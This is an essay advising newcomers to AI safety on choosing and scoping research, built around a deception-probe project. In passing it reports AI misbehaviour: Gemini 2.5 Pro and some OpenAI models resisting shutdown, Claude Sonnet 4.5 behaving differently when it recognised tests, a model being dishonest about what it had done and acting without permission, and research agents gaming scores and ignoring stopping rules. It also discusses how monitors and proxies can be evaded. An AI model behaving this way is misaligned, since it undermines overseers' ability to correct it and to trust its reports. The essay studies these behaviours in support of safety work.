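Experienced researchers can spend a long time improving a metric without getting closer to their goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team had hoped to break a model down into parts people could understand and use that understanding to help make advanced AI safe.

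The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations h as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, fᵢ measures how strongly it is present, b is a constant, and most of the fᵢ are zero. Researchers hoped that each direction would correspond to a concept, so that they could read off what the model was representing. They usually judged an SAE by how well it reconstructed the activations with a given number of active directions.

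By that standard the team made progress, finding designs with lower error. But it didn't know how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Nobody expected a perfect reconstruction, and larger SAEs kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left out as error. The team now thinks it learned rather little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what it wanted.

Testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on specific tasks was more informative. If an SAE's dictionary contained clean concepts, a probe built from a few of them should handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models were also disappointing. One study did find that SAEs made better classifiers of personal information, although they did worse than the alternatives on English-only data.

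Meanwhile, simpler methods were getting results. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better at this, although people had wanted them partly to find cleaner directions. The subtracted direction might have contained something related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it might have caused some of the misbehavior, but DeepMind's team thinks this is unlikely.

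DeepMind's team had a similar experience when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed the more elaborate methods they had planned to try if simple ones failed. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain the behavior in every model.

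The SAE research was technically competent, and the team doesn't regard it as worthless. SAEs have helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, including internal signs of whether a model has information about a particular person or place. But the team thinks the field invested more in SAEs than the results justified, and couldn't have noticed this from reconstruction error. The team now measures progress on tasks chosen to stand in for a safety goal. This is the team's own account, written in hindsight, and it accepts that reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time. Even so, twelve weeks is too short for a newcomer to discover such a mistake the same way.

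### The defence of work with no immediate use

A project with no bearing on safety today may still train its author, produce a tool, or turn out to matter later. DeepMind's team thinks the skills people gained from older interpretability work transfer well to the problems it now prefers, which gives some support to the training benefit. Tools are easier to justify when someone already needs them. For example, a dataset that three other groups need is a contribution even if its author never runs an experiment on it.

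In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues for work that may matter later. He has seen neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central. He also cites the older examples of number theory before modern encryption and theoretical physics before the atomic bomb. Having watched these changes, he worries about doing harm by steering people away from a topic that becomes important, and he would rather argue about particular claims than dismiss whole areas.

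He also answers people who say that interpretability has never improved a model. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method for explaining a classifier's decisions. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another kind of network.

Potts is optimistic about the long run but thinks interpretability has not come close to making AI safer so far. He gives the example of GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyze the model's internals. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behavior in the near term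 and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 tests came shortly after he wrote this and seem to be the kind of success he found missing, although the method that worked was simple.

Potts's argument supports keeping an area open and paying some people to work in it, but gives much less support to any one project. His list contains only fields that succeeded, so it can't show how often an obscure field becomes important. A field can also become important without making anything safer, as the atomic bomb illustrates, and most of the improvements he credits to interpretability are in capability. Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can justify a breakthrough in advance, but even if that's true, lacking a justification doesn't make a project likely to be a breakthrough. A newcomer who wants to spend twelve weeks on SAEs can cite Potts to explain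 why the subject deserves study, and can add that the project will teach them to work with a model's internals. If they also claim that the result will help catch deceptive models, they need a separate argument for that.

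## How can a newcomer tell whether a result would matter?

Anyone who claims that a project will help catch deceptive models can check the claim by writing the theory of impact as a chain of steps. The chain starts with a threat model and something nobody yet knows about the threat. It then describes an experiment that would reduce that uncertainty and the results it could produce. It ends with who would act on those results and what they would do differently.

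Here is the chain for the well-scoped lie-detection project, next to the attempt to gain a fraction of a point on a truthfulness dataset.

| Link | Test whether a probe trained on instructed lies detects spontaneous ones | Raise a probe's accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A model deceives its developer during training, and the developer carries on training it | The same |
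| Uncertainty | Whether probes trained on instructed lies miss spontaneous ones | Whether a new classifier beats the old one by half a point on simple factual statements |
| Experiment | Train on instructed lies, test on spontaneous ones, and compare with a monitor that reads only the text | Train both classifiers and compare their scores |
| Possible results | The probe carries over, or it doesn't, or reading the text works just as well | The new classifier scores higher, or it doesn't |
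| Who would act | The team that has to show a training run is safe, and the people who review its argument | Nobody the author can name |
| Changed action | Rely on the probe, retrain it on spontaneous lies, or drop it | None |

Both projects start from the same threat, so their introductions can look identical. The second chain fails at the uncertainty, because a developer worried about deception has many open questions, but they don't include which of two classifiers does slightly better on simple factual statements. Describing the threat more vividly wouldn't fix this, since the threat was never the problem. The project needs to address a different uncertainty, which usually requires different data.

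It also helps to fill in the chain backward, starting with a decision and asking which result would reverse it. If the team would do the same thing whatever the experiment showed, the chain fails even if every box is filled in. Researchers disagree about how early a project needs such a chain.

### Who would act on a lie-detection result

The last two links of the well-scoped project can refer to a real process. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.) Ideally, OpenAI says, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as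 a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, and treats full safety cases as a goal because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines also identify who would act on a result. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The guidelines also call for monitoring that catches most known kinds of misaligned behavior.

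Suppose a training team uses a deception probe as one of its monitors, and the probe was trained on lies that models were instructed to tell. If a newcomer has shown that such probes miss many spontaneous lies, whoever writes the dissent report can cite that result. The leaders can then delay the training run until the team has tested its own probe on spontaneous lies.

OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to external release. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes that restrict what the model can reach. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI then proposed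 shared capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

The chain still has weak spots. OpenAI says its monitors use a model's reasoning and actions, so a probe that reads activations would be an addition to them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a study of lies told to customers would need a different last link. And a newcomer's result will probably come from an open model much smaller than the ones OpenAI is deciding about.

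The first person to act would probably be a researcher who works on monitoring and repeats the test on a company's own model. Adding that person makes the chain longer and more believable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, says it would be excited to see better monitoring for deception and scheming, although it has found significant conceptual problems with naive approaches. It likes probes because they reuse computation the model has already done, so they add little computation of their own and can serve as a first layer of defense, followed by more computationally intensive checks.

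Evidence of deception also contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, so an outsider can't tell whether the deception alone would have stopped the release. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests of Astra, and a company that acts on such tests might still ignore an outsider's study of a small open model.

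### Two pages and a question

Researchers are badly placed to judge their own chain of reasoning for why a result would matter. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a low-effort way to get other people's judgment. He writes a document of about two pages that sets out the problem and his motivation, a possible solution, and the experiments he would run. He sends it to people whose views on AI safety he respects and to people who know how hard the experiments would be. He says the most relevant comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He has found people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, particularly good at spotting this.

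A newcomer can ask readers, "Suppose this works perfectly. What would you do differently?" Assuming success sets feasibility aside and makes it harder for readers to avoid the question of whether the result would matter. If they are asked only whether the project sounds interesting, they can say yes to be kind or just comment on the choice of model.

For the truthfulness benchmark, the answer is probably "nothing". For the well-scoped project, someone who runs monitors might reply that they already use a language model to read every transcript and would add a probe only if it caught lies the model missed. The newcomer could then improve the project before starting it, by making the comparison between the probe and reading the text the main experiment rather than leaving it until the last week.

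The document can be just as useful in the middle of a project. Perez advises junior researchers against splitting their time between two projects, but they can write two pages about an alternative without running any experiments. If other people find the alternative interesting, they can pause their current project for a week to test it. MATS fellows will write something similar anyway, because they have to justify their projects in a graded research plan.

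A few readers can all be wrong, especially if they share a view of what matters, so it helps to ask which link in the argument they doubt. "I don't think models lie like that" and "I believe the result, but nobody uses probes" are different objections, and the newcomer can look for evidence on each.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

Even a complete chain has a gap between the experiment and the threat, because the systems people worry about most don't exist yet. DeepMind's team adopted a method for dealing with this gap after it made technical progress on sparse autoencoders but learned little about whether they were useful.

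The team starts from a theory of impact and picks a problem that has to be solved along the way, its North Star. It then looks for a proxy task, something it can measure on today's models. Researchers check the task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need another task.

The team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script, followed this pattern. The North Star was to tell whether behavior that looks misaligned really is or has a harmless explanation. This matters because a developer whose model put a security hole into monitoring code should raise the alarm and fix the problem thoroughly if the model was scheming, but may need only a smaller fix if it was confused.

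The proxy task was to explain this one behavior, and the researchers succeeded when a clearer prompt ended the resistance. That counted as progress because they had used evidence to choose between a worrying explanation and a harmless one, as a developer would have to do in a serious case.

The problem was still easier than the real one, because Gemini resisted openly and often enough for the researchers to repeat the experiment. A model that schemes while avoiding detection might misbehave rarely and leave no conclusive evidence.

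For lie detection, the long-term goal might be a monitor that takes little compute to run and catches strategic deception in models more capable than the people checking them. Training a detector on instructed lies and testing it on spontaneous ones is a reasonable proxy task, since a monitor for future models will also have to catch lies unlike its training examples. A half-point gain on a truthfulness dataset would matter little, because hardly anyone would think it brought such a monitor closer.

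A newcomer can make the proxy more like the real problem by limiting the information they use. DeepMind's team suggests imitating the supervision of a superhuman system by showing the model's outputs only to a weaker model. In the lie-detection project, the weaker model would have to read the text in the newcomer's place to provide the comparison, and the newcomer would use the true answers only for the final scoring.

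### When the proxy drifts

The main objection to this method is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. DeepMind's team raises the objection itself, with the example of a lie detector. A detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning, could score very well on a benchmark full of them and still miss strategic deception.

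Proxies can also have unintended shortcuts. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and investigators who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. DeepMind's team considers this a good proxy for understanding a model. But the investigators also had a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents from the training that created the goal. Some of the successful methods were essentially sophisticated searches for those documents, and it's unclear whether they would work on a model whose hidden goal nobody had planted.

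To guard against misleading proxies, the team advises researchers to ask regularly how a proxy could fail to track what they care about and what they would miss by looking only at the score. They should also test on different data, keep comparing the proxy with the North Star, and change the proxy when the two diverge.

One reviewer of the method thinks this leaves open the hardest question, which is how a researcher would know that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. That seems right, because researchers wouldn't need the proxy if they could measure the goal directly, and a test on different data is only another proxy.

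Another possible response is to optimize less. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end but not very helpful during the research. He is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's team admires that team's results but thinks they depended on conditions most readers won't share, including unusually good research taste.

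Newcomers can borrow part of Lindsey's approach. A project that compares two or three probes once optimizes the proxy far less than one that tries two hundred variants and keeps the best. Newcomers can also hold out one kind of deception, such as lies of omission, and test on it only after choosing the final probe. A large drop in the score would suggest that the probe had learned the quirks of its benchmark. A small drop would be encouraging, though it couldn't show that the probe would work on a future model that was trying to evade it.

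### A checklist for actionable results

For projects that study a model's internals, such as probing, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, also offers a more detailed check. It calls interpretability work actionable if the insights guide people toward a goal outside interpretability, through decisions they would not have made otherwise. The two criteria are how precisely the work specifies the decision and how well it supports the claim that the decision helps. A project described only as something that "could inform safety research" would score close to zero on both.

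Their checklist has six steps, given here with the lie-detection project filled in:

1. Define a specific problem to solve eventually. Here it is that monitors may miss spontaneous lies.
2. Identify the audience. Developers who build monitors need results for individual examples, while an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.
3. Propose a concrete action, such as adding spontaneous lies to a probe's training data.
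4. Where possible, carry out the action and measure its effect. The newcomer would retrain the probe with those lies added and count how many more it catches.
5. Test in realistic settings, with large models and data that nobody constructed for the purpose.
6. Judge success by practical standards. The method should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting, work across models and settings, leave unrelated abilities intact, and give explanations that its audience can use.

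The fourth step is easy to overlook, but it may add only a day or two to this project. The fifth is the hardest for newcomers, who may not have access to a large model's activations or natural examples of strategic deception. They can instead use the largest open model they can run and say how their scenarios differ from real use.

Many researchers who care about actionability still don't achieve it. Orgad and colleagues report that for 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. They don't want every project to be actionable right away, and they accept that exploratory work with no proposed action can give others something to build on.

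The checklist can't replace the chain, because Orgad and colleagues count better performance as a worthwhile goal alongside safety. Someone who used a model's internals to make a chatbot more accurate could complete all six steps without naming a threat.

### Comparing projects with invented numbers

A newcomer with several possible projects can turn the chain into a rough expected value:

expected value = P(clear result) × P(the result changes a decision) × value of the change

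The second probability is conditional on the project having produced a clear result. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the values are in arbitrary units.

| Project | Chance of a clear result | Chance that it changes a decision | Value of the change | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve deceptive AI | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1000 | 0.5 |
| Gain a fraction of a point on a truthfulness dataset | 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.009 |
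| Test whether a probe carries over to spontaneous lies | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

The well-scoped project has a slightly higher expected value. But if the grand project's chance of a clear result is 0.002 instead of 0.001, its expected value doubles to 1.0 and becomes the higher of the two. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for something that has never been done, so a newcomer can't use these figures to choose between the projects.

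The benchmark project's last place is much less likely to change. Its expected value would have to be almost ninety times as high to match the well-scoped project's, and even if a clear result were certain, it would only rise from 0.009 to 0.01. The newcomer would have to argue that people are far more likely to act on the result than the table's estimate.

To do this calculation, the author also has to decide which results count. The 0.4 for the well-scoped project is the chance of either a clear yes or a clear no. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.25 and the chance of a no is 0.15, and only a no would change anyone's plans, because developers already assume that probes carry over. The expected value is then 0.15 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.3, which is below the grand project's original figure.

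The formula leaves out whether somebody else would have produced the result anyway. If another group has an even chance of publishing the same probe comparison in time, the well-scoped project's value falls from 0.8 to 0.4. One commenter on Perez's interview argued that, for this reason, projects have almost no effect when they are chosen for being quick and cover subjects people are already discussing. Perez replied that some promising research agendas have too few people working on them.

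Some of these guesses are easier to improve than others. A few days of trial experiments would give the newcomer a better idea of whether 0.4 is reasonable, and people who run monitors can say whether 0.1 is too generous, but the 0.001 would remain a guess.

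## How is a large question cut down to a first experiment?

A few days of trial experiments can replace some of the guesswork, but only if the question is small enough to test. A newcomer can cut a question as large as "solve deceptive AI" down to a first week's work by settling six things, roughly in this order.

| Choice | For the lie-detection project |
|---|---|
| One threat model | A model deceives its developer during training, and the developer carries on training it |
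| One claim the threat depends on | Some lies leave no sign in the text that a monitor would notice |
| One observable consequence | A text monitor passes some spontaneous lies, and a probe flags some of those |
| One small model and dataset | Gemma-2-2B, with questions from the MASK honesty benchmark |
| One baseline | A fresh copy of Gemma-2-2B that reads each answer and rates how likely it is to be a lie |
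| The result that ends the project | The probe flags fewer than one in five of the lies that the text monitor missed |

The question narrows most in the second row. The threat depends on many claims, including that models will have some reason to lie and that developers will rely on what models say. The newcomer needs to choose a claim that an experiment on today's models could show to be wrong. A week of experiments on a small model would reveal almost nothing about whether future systems will have goals that give them a reason to lie.

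Gemma-2-2B is an open model with about two billion parameters, small enough to run on one rented graphics processor (GPU). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used it as the test model for deception, so it presumably lies under pressure often enough to study. MASK suits the project because its neutral questions help separate lies from honest mistakes. The newcomer should drop any question that explicitly asks for a falsehood, because the model would then be lying on instruction.

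The baseline is a copy of the same model because a much larger one might produce the right answers on its own. Developers won't have that advantage when the model they are checking is more capable than its checkers.

The last row needs a number, chosen before there are any results. Suppose the newcomer has 100 spontaneous lies and sets both detectors so that each wrongly flags 5 percent of honest answers. If the text monitor misses 40 of the lies, a probe that had learned nothing would still flag about two of them by chance. It would flag eight or more less than once in a thousand tries, so eight is a reasonable threshold. A newcomer who gets five without having written down a threshold will probably try another layer.

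Using both detectors together could wrongly flag up to 10 percent of honest answers, so even a result above the bar needs a fair comparison with a text monitor that is allowed to wrongly flag 10 percent on its own.

### Which step to do first

Most people start with the part they already know how to do. For this project, an engineer might build a tidy system for extracting activations from several models before finding out that the models rarely lie unless told to. Steinhardt (2018) describes once working this way in *Research as a stochastic decision process*. He would finish the easy parts, meet a fundamental obstacle in the hard part, and have to throw away both the plan and the finished work.

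He recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time, which usually means the step most likely to fail for each day it takes. Suppose step A, collecting spontaneous lies with labels the newcomer trusts, takes 2 days and ends the project 60 percent of the time. Step B, building the system for several models, takes 10 days and ends it 20 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The expected time spent is

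A first: 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 days

B first: 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 days

Both orders involve the same work and the same chance of success, but starting with A often saves time because the newcomer can skip B, the long step.

For any two steps with durations t and chances of failure q, starting with A costs t_A + (1 − q_A)t_B, and starting with B costs t_B + (1 − q_B)t_A. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first whenever

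q_A / t_A > q_B / t_B

In the example, this is 0.3 per day compared with 0.02. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which step to do first. It can make sense to do a fairly safe step that takes an hour before a hard one that takes a month.

The calculation assumes that a step reveals its failure only at the end. Steinhardt also gives a version in which failure can show up at any moment, with a constant rate of

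λ = ln(1/p) / t

where p is the chance that the step succeeds. The two versions can disagree. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a hard task takes 4 hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If failures appear only at the end, doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average and doing the hard one first saves 18. If they can appear partway through, the hard task has the slightly higher rate, 0.23 per hour against 0.21, and should go first. When the answer is this close the order hardly matters, and he admits that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong. For steps A and B the two versions agree by a wide margin.

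Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and Steinhardt sorts them into rough groups. He reports that he made little research progress for over a year before adopting the approach, then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped. This is one researcher's record, but the arithmetic still holds if the newcomer can tell which steps will probably fail.

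A researcher can also test a step before completing it. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before setting up the rest. For the lie-detection project, reading 50 answers in an afternoon will give a fair idea of whether collecting 100 lies is realistic.

### A plan for the first week

| Day | Work | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
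| 1 | Write down the six choices. Put 50 MASK questions to the model, with the neutral version of each, and read every answer. Start the full set running overnight. | The model tells hardly any clear lies |
| 2 | Label the answers automatically. Label 50 of them by hand without looking at the automatic labels, then compare. | Far fewer than 100 lies, or frequent disagreement about the labels |
| 3 | Run the text monitor on the lies and on honest answers to similar questions. | The monitor catches nearly every lie |
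| 4 | Collect instructed lies, record the activations and train the probe. Train a second probe on half of the spontaneous lies and test it on the other half. | The second probe does no better than guessing |
| 5 | Count how many of the missed lies the first probe flags. Read some of its mistakes. Write two pages and decide what to do next. | Fewer than one in five |

Most engineers would want to build the probe first, but the newcomer should leave it until Thursday, after checking that the model does lie, that the labels are sound and that the text monitor misses some of the lies. Each check takes about a day, and failing any of them could end the project.

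The target of 100 lies is meant to limit sampling error. A detection rate near 50 percent, measured on 100 lies, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. On 25 lies the margin is about 20 points, too wide to measure a modest difference reliably. If one question in ten produces a lie, the newcomer needs about 1,000 questions, which a model this small can answer overnight. If only one in a hundred does, they would need about 10,000, and changing the questions would be better.

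The second probe on day 4 is what Steinhardt calls a ceiling, a version given an unfair advantage to show how well the real one could possibly do. Its training data includes spontaneous lies, and the first probe's doesn't. If both fail, the problem may be the layer, the model or the labels, and the week's experiment has shown nothing about instructed lies as training data. If only the first fails, the likely cause is that it was trained on instructed lies. Luikham's study included the same comparison.

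A failure on Friday ends this version of the project, but it doesn't show that probes can't help. Steinhardt warns that someone who tries an approach once has usually tested a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. He asks why an attempt failed so that he can avoid others that would fail for the same reason, and he doesn't treat losing enthusiasm for an idea as ruling it out. Reading the probe's mistakes might show that it misses mainly lies of omission, which would suggest a more specific question for the following week.

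A good result would be limited too, since a two-billion-parameter model lying about benchmark questions is far from the threat in the first row. The natural next step is to repeat the test on a larger model. Chen and colleagues found that their best method for reducing deception in Gemma-2-2B still worked on a model 4.5 times the size, but theirs was a training method, so the finding is only mildly encouraging about whether a probe would also work on a larger model.

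### How long to spend before and after that week

Someone who has never trained a probe will need more than five days to complete a first experiment that uses one. In September 2025, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who also mentors MATS fellows, set out a schedule for people learning mechanistic interpretability, the study of models through their internal workings. He allows at most a month for the basics, which include writing a small language model from scratch and learning to use probes. Newcomers then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they review what they learned and move to something else unless the project is going very well.

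He also sets limits within a project. Someone who has learned nothing for two hours should change their approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. Before starting any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, they should consider whether something quicker would teach them as much.

The two-hour limit makes sense for experiments that finish in minutes, as they often do in this field, but it would be useless to someone whose training run takes all night. A researcher can meet the limit by learning something even if the experiment fails, so a morning spent discovering that half the labels are wrong would count as productive.

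Nanda also says that many people get stuck looking for the best early project, when they would do better to start something and let ideas come later. Some grow too attached to their first project, which he says was probably badly chosen. Others switch ideas so often that they never learn how to get unstuck. He advises against projects that need a lot of computing power or build on highly technical papers. One of his suggested first projects, which is close to the running example, is to repeat a well-known study of truth probes on a newer model, see how well the probes generalize, and try to break them.

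The schedule's month of basics and two to four weeks of small projects would take up six to eight weeks of a twelve-week fellowship, so a fellow should get through most of it before arriving. He also tells beginners to put off worrying about research taste, which is easier when the question comes from a mentor or an existing paper.

His default of moving on after a sprint is compatible with Steinhardt's reluctance to call an idea dead. A learner can leave a project because another would teach them more, but they need much stronger evidence to tell other people that the approach doesn't work.

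### Slow loops and when to switch

Perez looks for two warning signs before starting a project. The first is an experiment loop longer than a day, because the researcher can no longer start a run in the evening and have the result by morning. A loop longer than a week is worse. The second is a month of upfront work before the first result. He makes exceptions for ideas good enough to justify that much work, and thinks training on human feedback may have been one, since it plausibly took OpenAI's alignment team many person-months to get going. Otherwise he would look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal.

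One of his own projects shows how much time a slow loop can waste. He wanted to test whether models would express undesirable aims such as seeking power. He wrote a few tests himself and sent them to a data company, whose workers wrote more, with about a week between rounds. Eventually he decided that a language model should be able to write them. After a weekend of trying he had working tests, and he ended up with hundreds.

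Asking people to write the pressured questions for the week's plan would bring back the same delay. Using MASK avoids it, and a language model could write more questions if the newcomer ran short. But invented scenarios may not resemble real deception, an objection that Smith and colleagues raised.

He also argues for a single project because each one takes up a fixed amount of time before any work gets done. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces close to nothing, because reading, meetings and remembering where things stand fill the time. At 30 hours they have perhaps 10 productive ones. By that reckoning, 40 hours on one project leaves 20 productive hours, while splitting them evenly between two leaves almost none. He thinks the returns rise even faster at longer hours, when the researcher has the whole codebase in mind. The figures are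 rough impressions, and the 60-hour weeks he mentions aren't realistic for everyone, but a newcomer probably does need more time to keep a second project going than an experienced researcher would.

Researchers with only one project find it harder to notice that it should end. Perez describes a common trap in which a project makes some progress but never produces a clear result. The researcher can nearly always justify another week, so it is better to ask whether that week would yield more on the best alternative, which requires having a specific one in mind. Perez adds that leaving for something more exciting is emotionally easier than admitting that a project has failed. On the Friday of the plan, the newcomer could use half a page of the write-up to describe the next most promising project and ask readers which of the two they would continue.

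He didn't quite follow the rule himself. He was spending about a fifth of his time on the tests and the rest on another project, and the results of that weekend persuaded him to switch. He had more experience by then, and the tests needed little of his attention while other people wrote the questions.

### What AI agents change

Engineers used to have an advantage in a week like this one because days 2 to 4 are mostly code, but AI agents can now write and run most of that code.

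*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how much further they can go. The researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has drifted from what a model was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPU time. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would.

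They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People did step in to patch a fault in the software that ran them, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

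The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but discarded the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had 110 hours left. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

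Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon begin runaway self-improvement. But the papers never passed the agents' own reviewing tool either, and a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems. The team planned further tests with newer models, which may not have these weaknesses.

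Chen and colleagues gave agents a very different kind of task, one with a score to improve. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, and each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

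(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. The evaluators threw out methods that clearly damaged general capability.

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Together, their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

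Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The researchers couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A separate comparison is more troubling for newcomers, because thirty runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. If experienced researchers' ideas made no measurable difference there, a newcomer's idea for lowering a deception score probably won't either.

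Together, the studies suggest that skill at execution matters much less when someone has already defined the score. Raising the score on a truthfulness dataset by half a point was always a poor contribution to safety, and now an agent can attempt it. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run their agent, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Such a project can still serve as practice if the newcomer does the work themselves.

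The agents in the open-ended study mainly lacked judgment. Newcomers are short of it too, so they can't simply leave the engineering to an agent and supply the research taste themselves. But some of the remaining work depends more on patience and on knowing what the project is for than on taste. Someone has to read the 50 answers, decide whether an evasive one counts as a lie, and notice that the test set is too small. Someone also has to build benchmarks for failures that don't have one, and Chen and colleagues see choosing and building benchmarks as the human part of the job. If a newcomer turned a handful of real deceptive transcripts into a reliable test, agents could then build on it.

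Labels need particular care. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success. Automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that both the agents and the people checking them miss, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result. Deciding which answers are spontaneous lies is a small task of this kind. If the newcomer lets an agent label the data, train the probe and write up the score, the same mistaken idea of a lie could affect all three steps.

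Agents also change which projects are feasible, though unevenly. If the month of fixed overhead that worries Perez is mostly programming, an agent may cut it to days. If it's mostly training runs, or waiting for people to label data, an agent won't shorten it much. An agent also doesn't give "Solve deceptive AI" a first step, because someone would still have to tell it what counts as success. Left to choose for itself, it might well write a thorough report on a question that nobody finds interesting, as the agents in the NeurIPS study did.

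A newcomer can have an agent write the code for days 2 to 4 and do the first and last days themselves. If a language model wrote most of the code, Nanda recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing, in case it introduced a bug. The newcomer should also count the attempts. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score through random variation. An agent told to "get the probe working" could do this overnight, and meeting the one-in-five bar would then mean very little. Writing the stopping rule into the agent's instructions may not be enough, since the agents in the NeurIPS study acknowledged explicit rules about how long to explore and later ignored them.

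## Should a first project start from the problem or from a promising experiment?

The week's plan for the lie-detection project began with a threat and worked down to an experiment, but many researchers start with an experiment. Someone trying out a new open model might notice that it lies more often when the truth would embarrass the company in its scenario. They could run fifty variations that afternoon and only then ask who might use the result.

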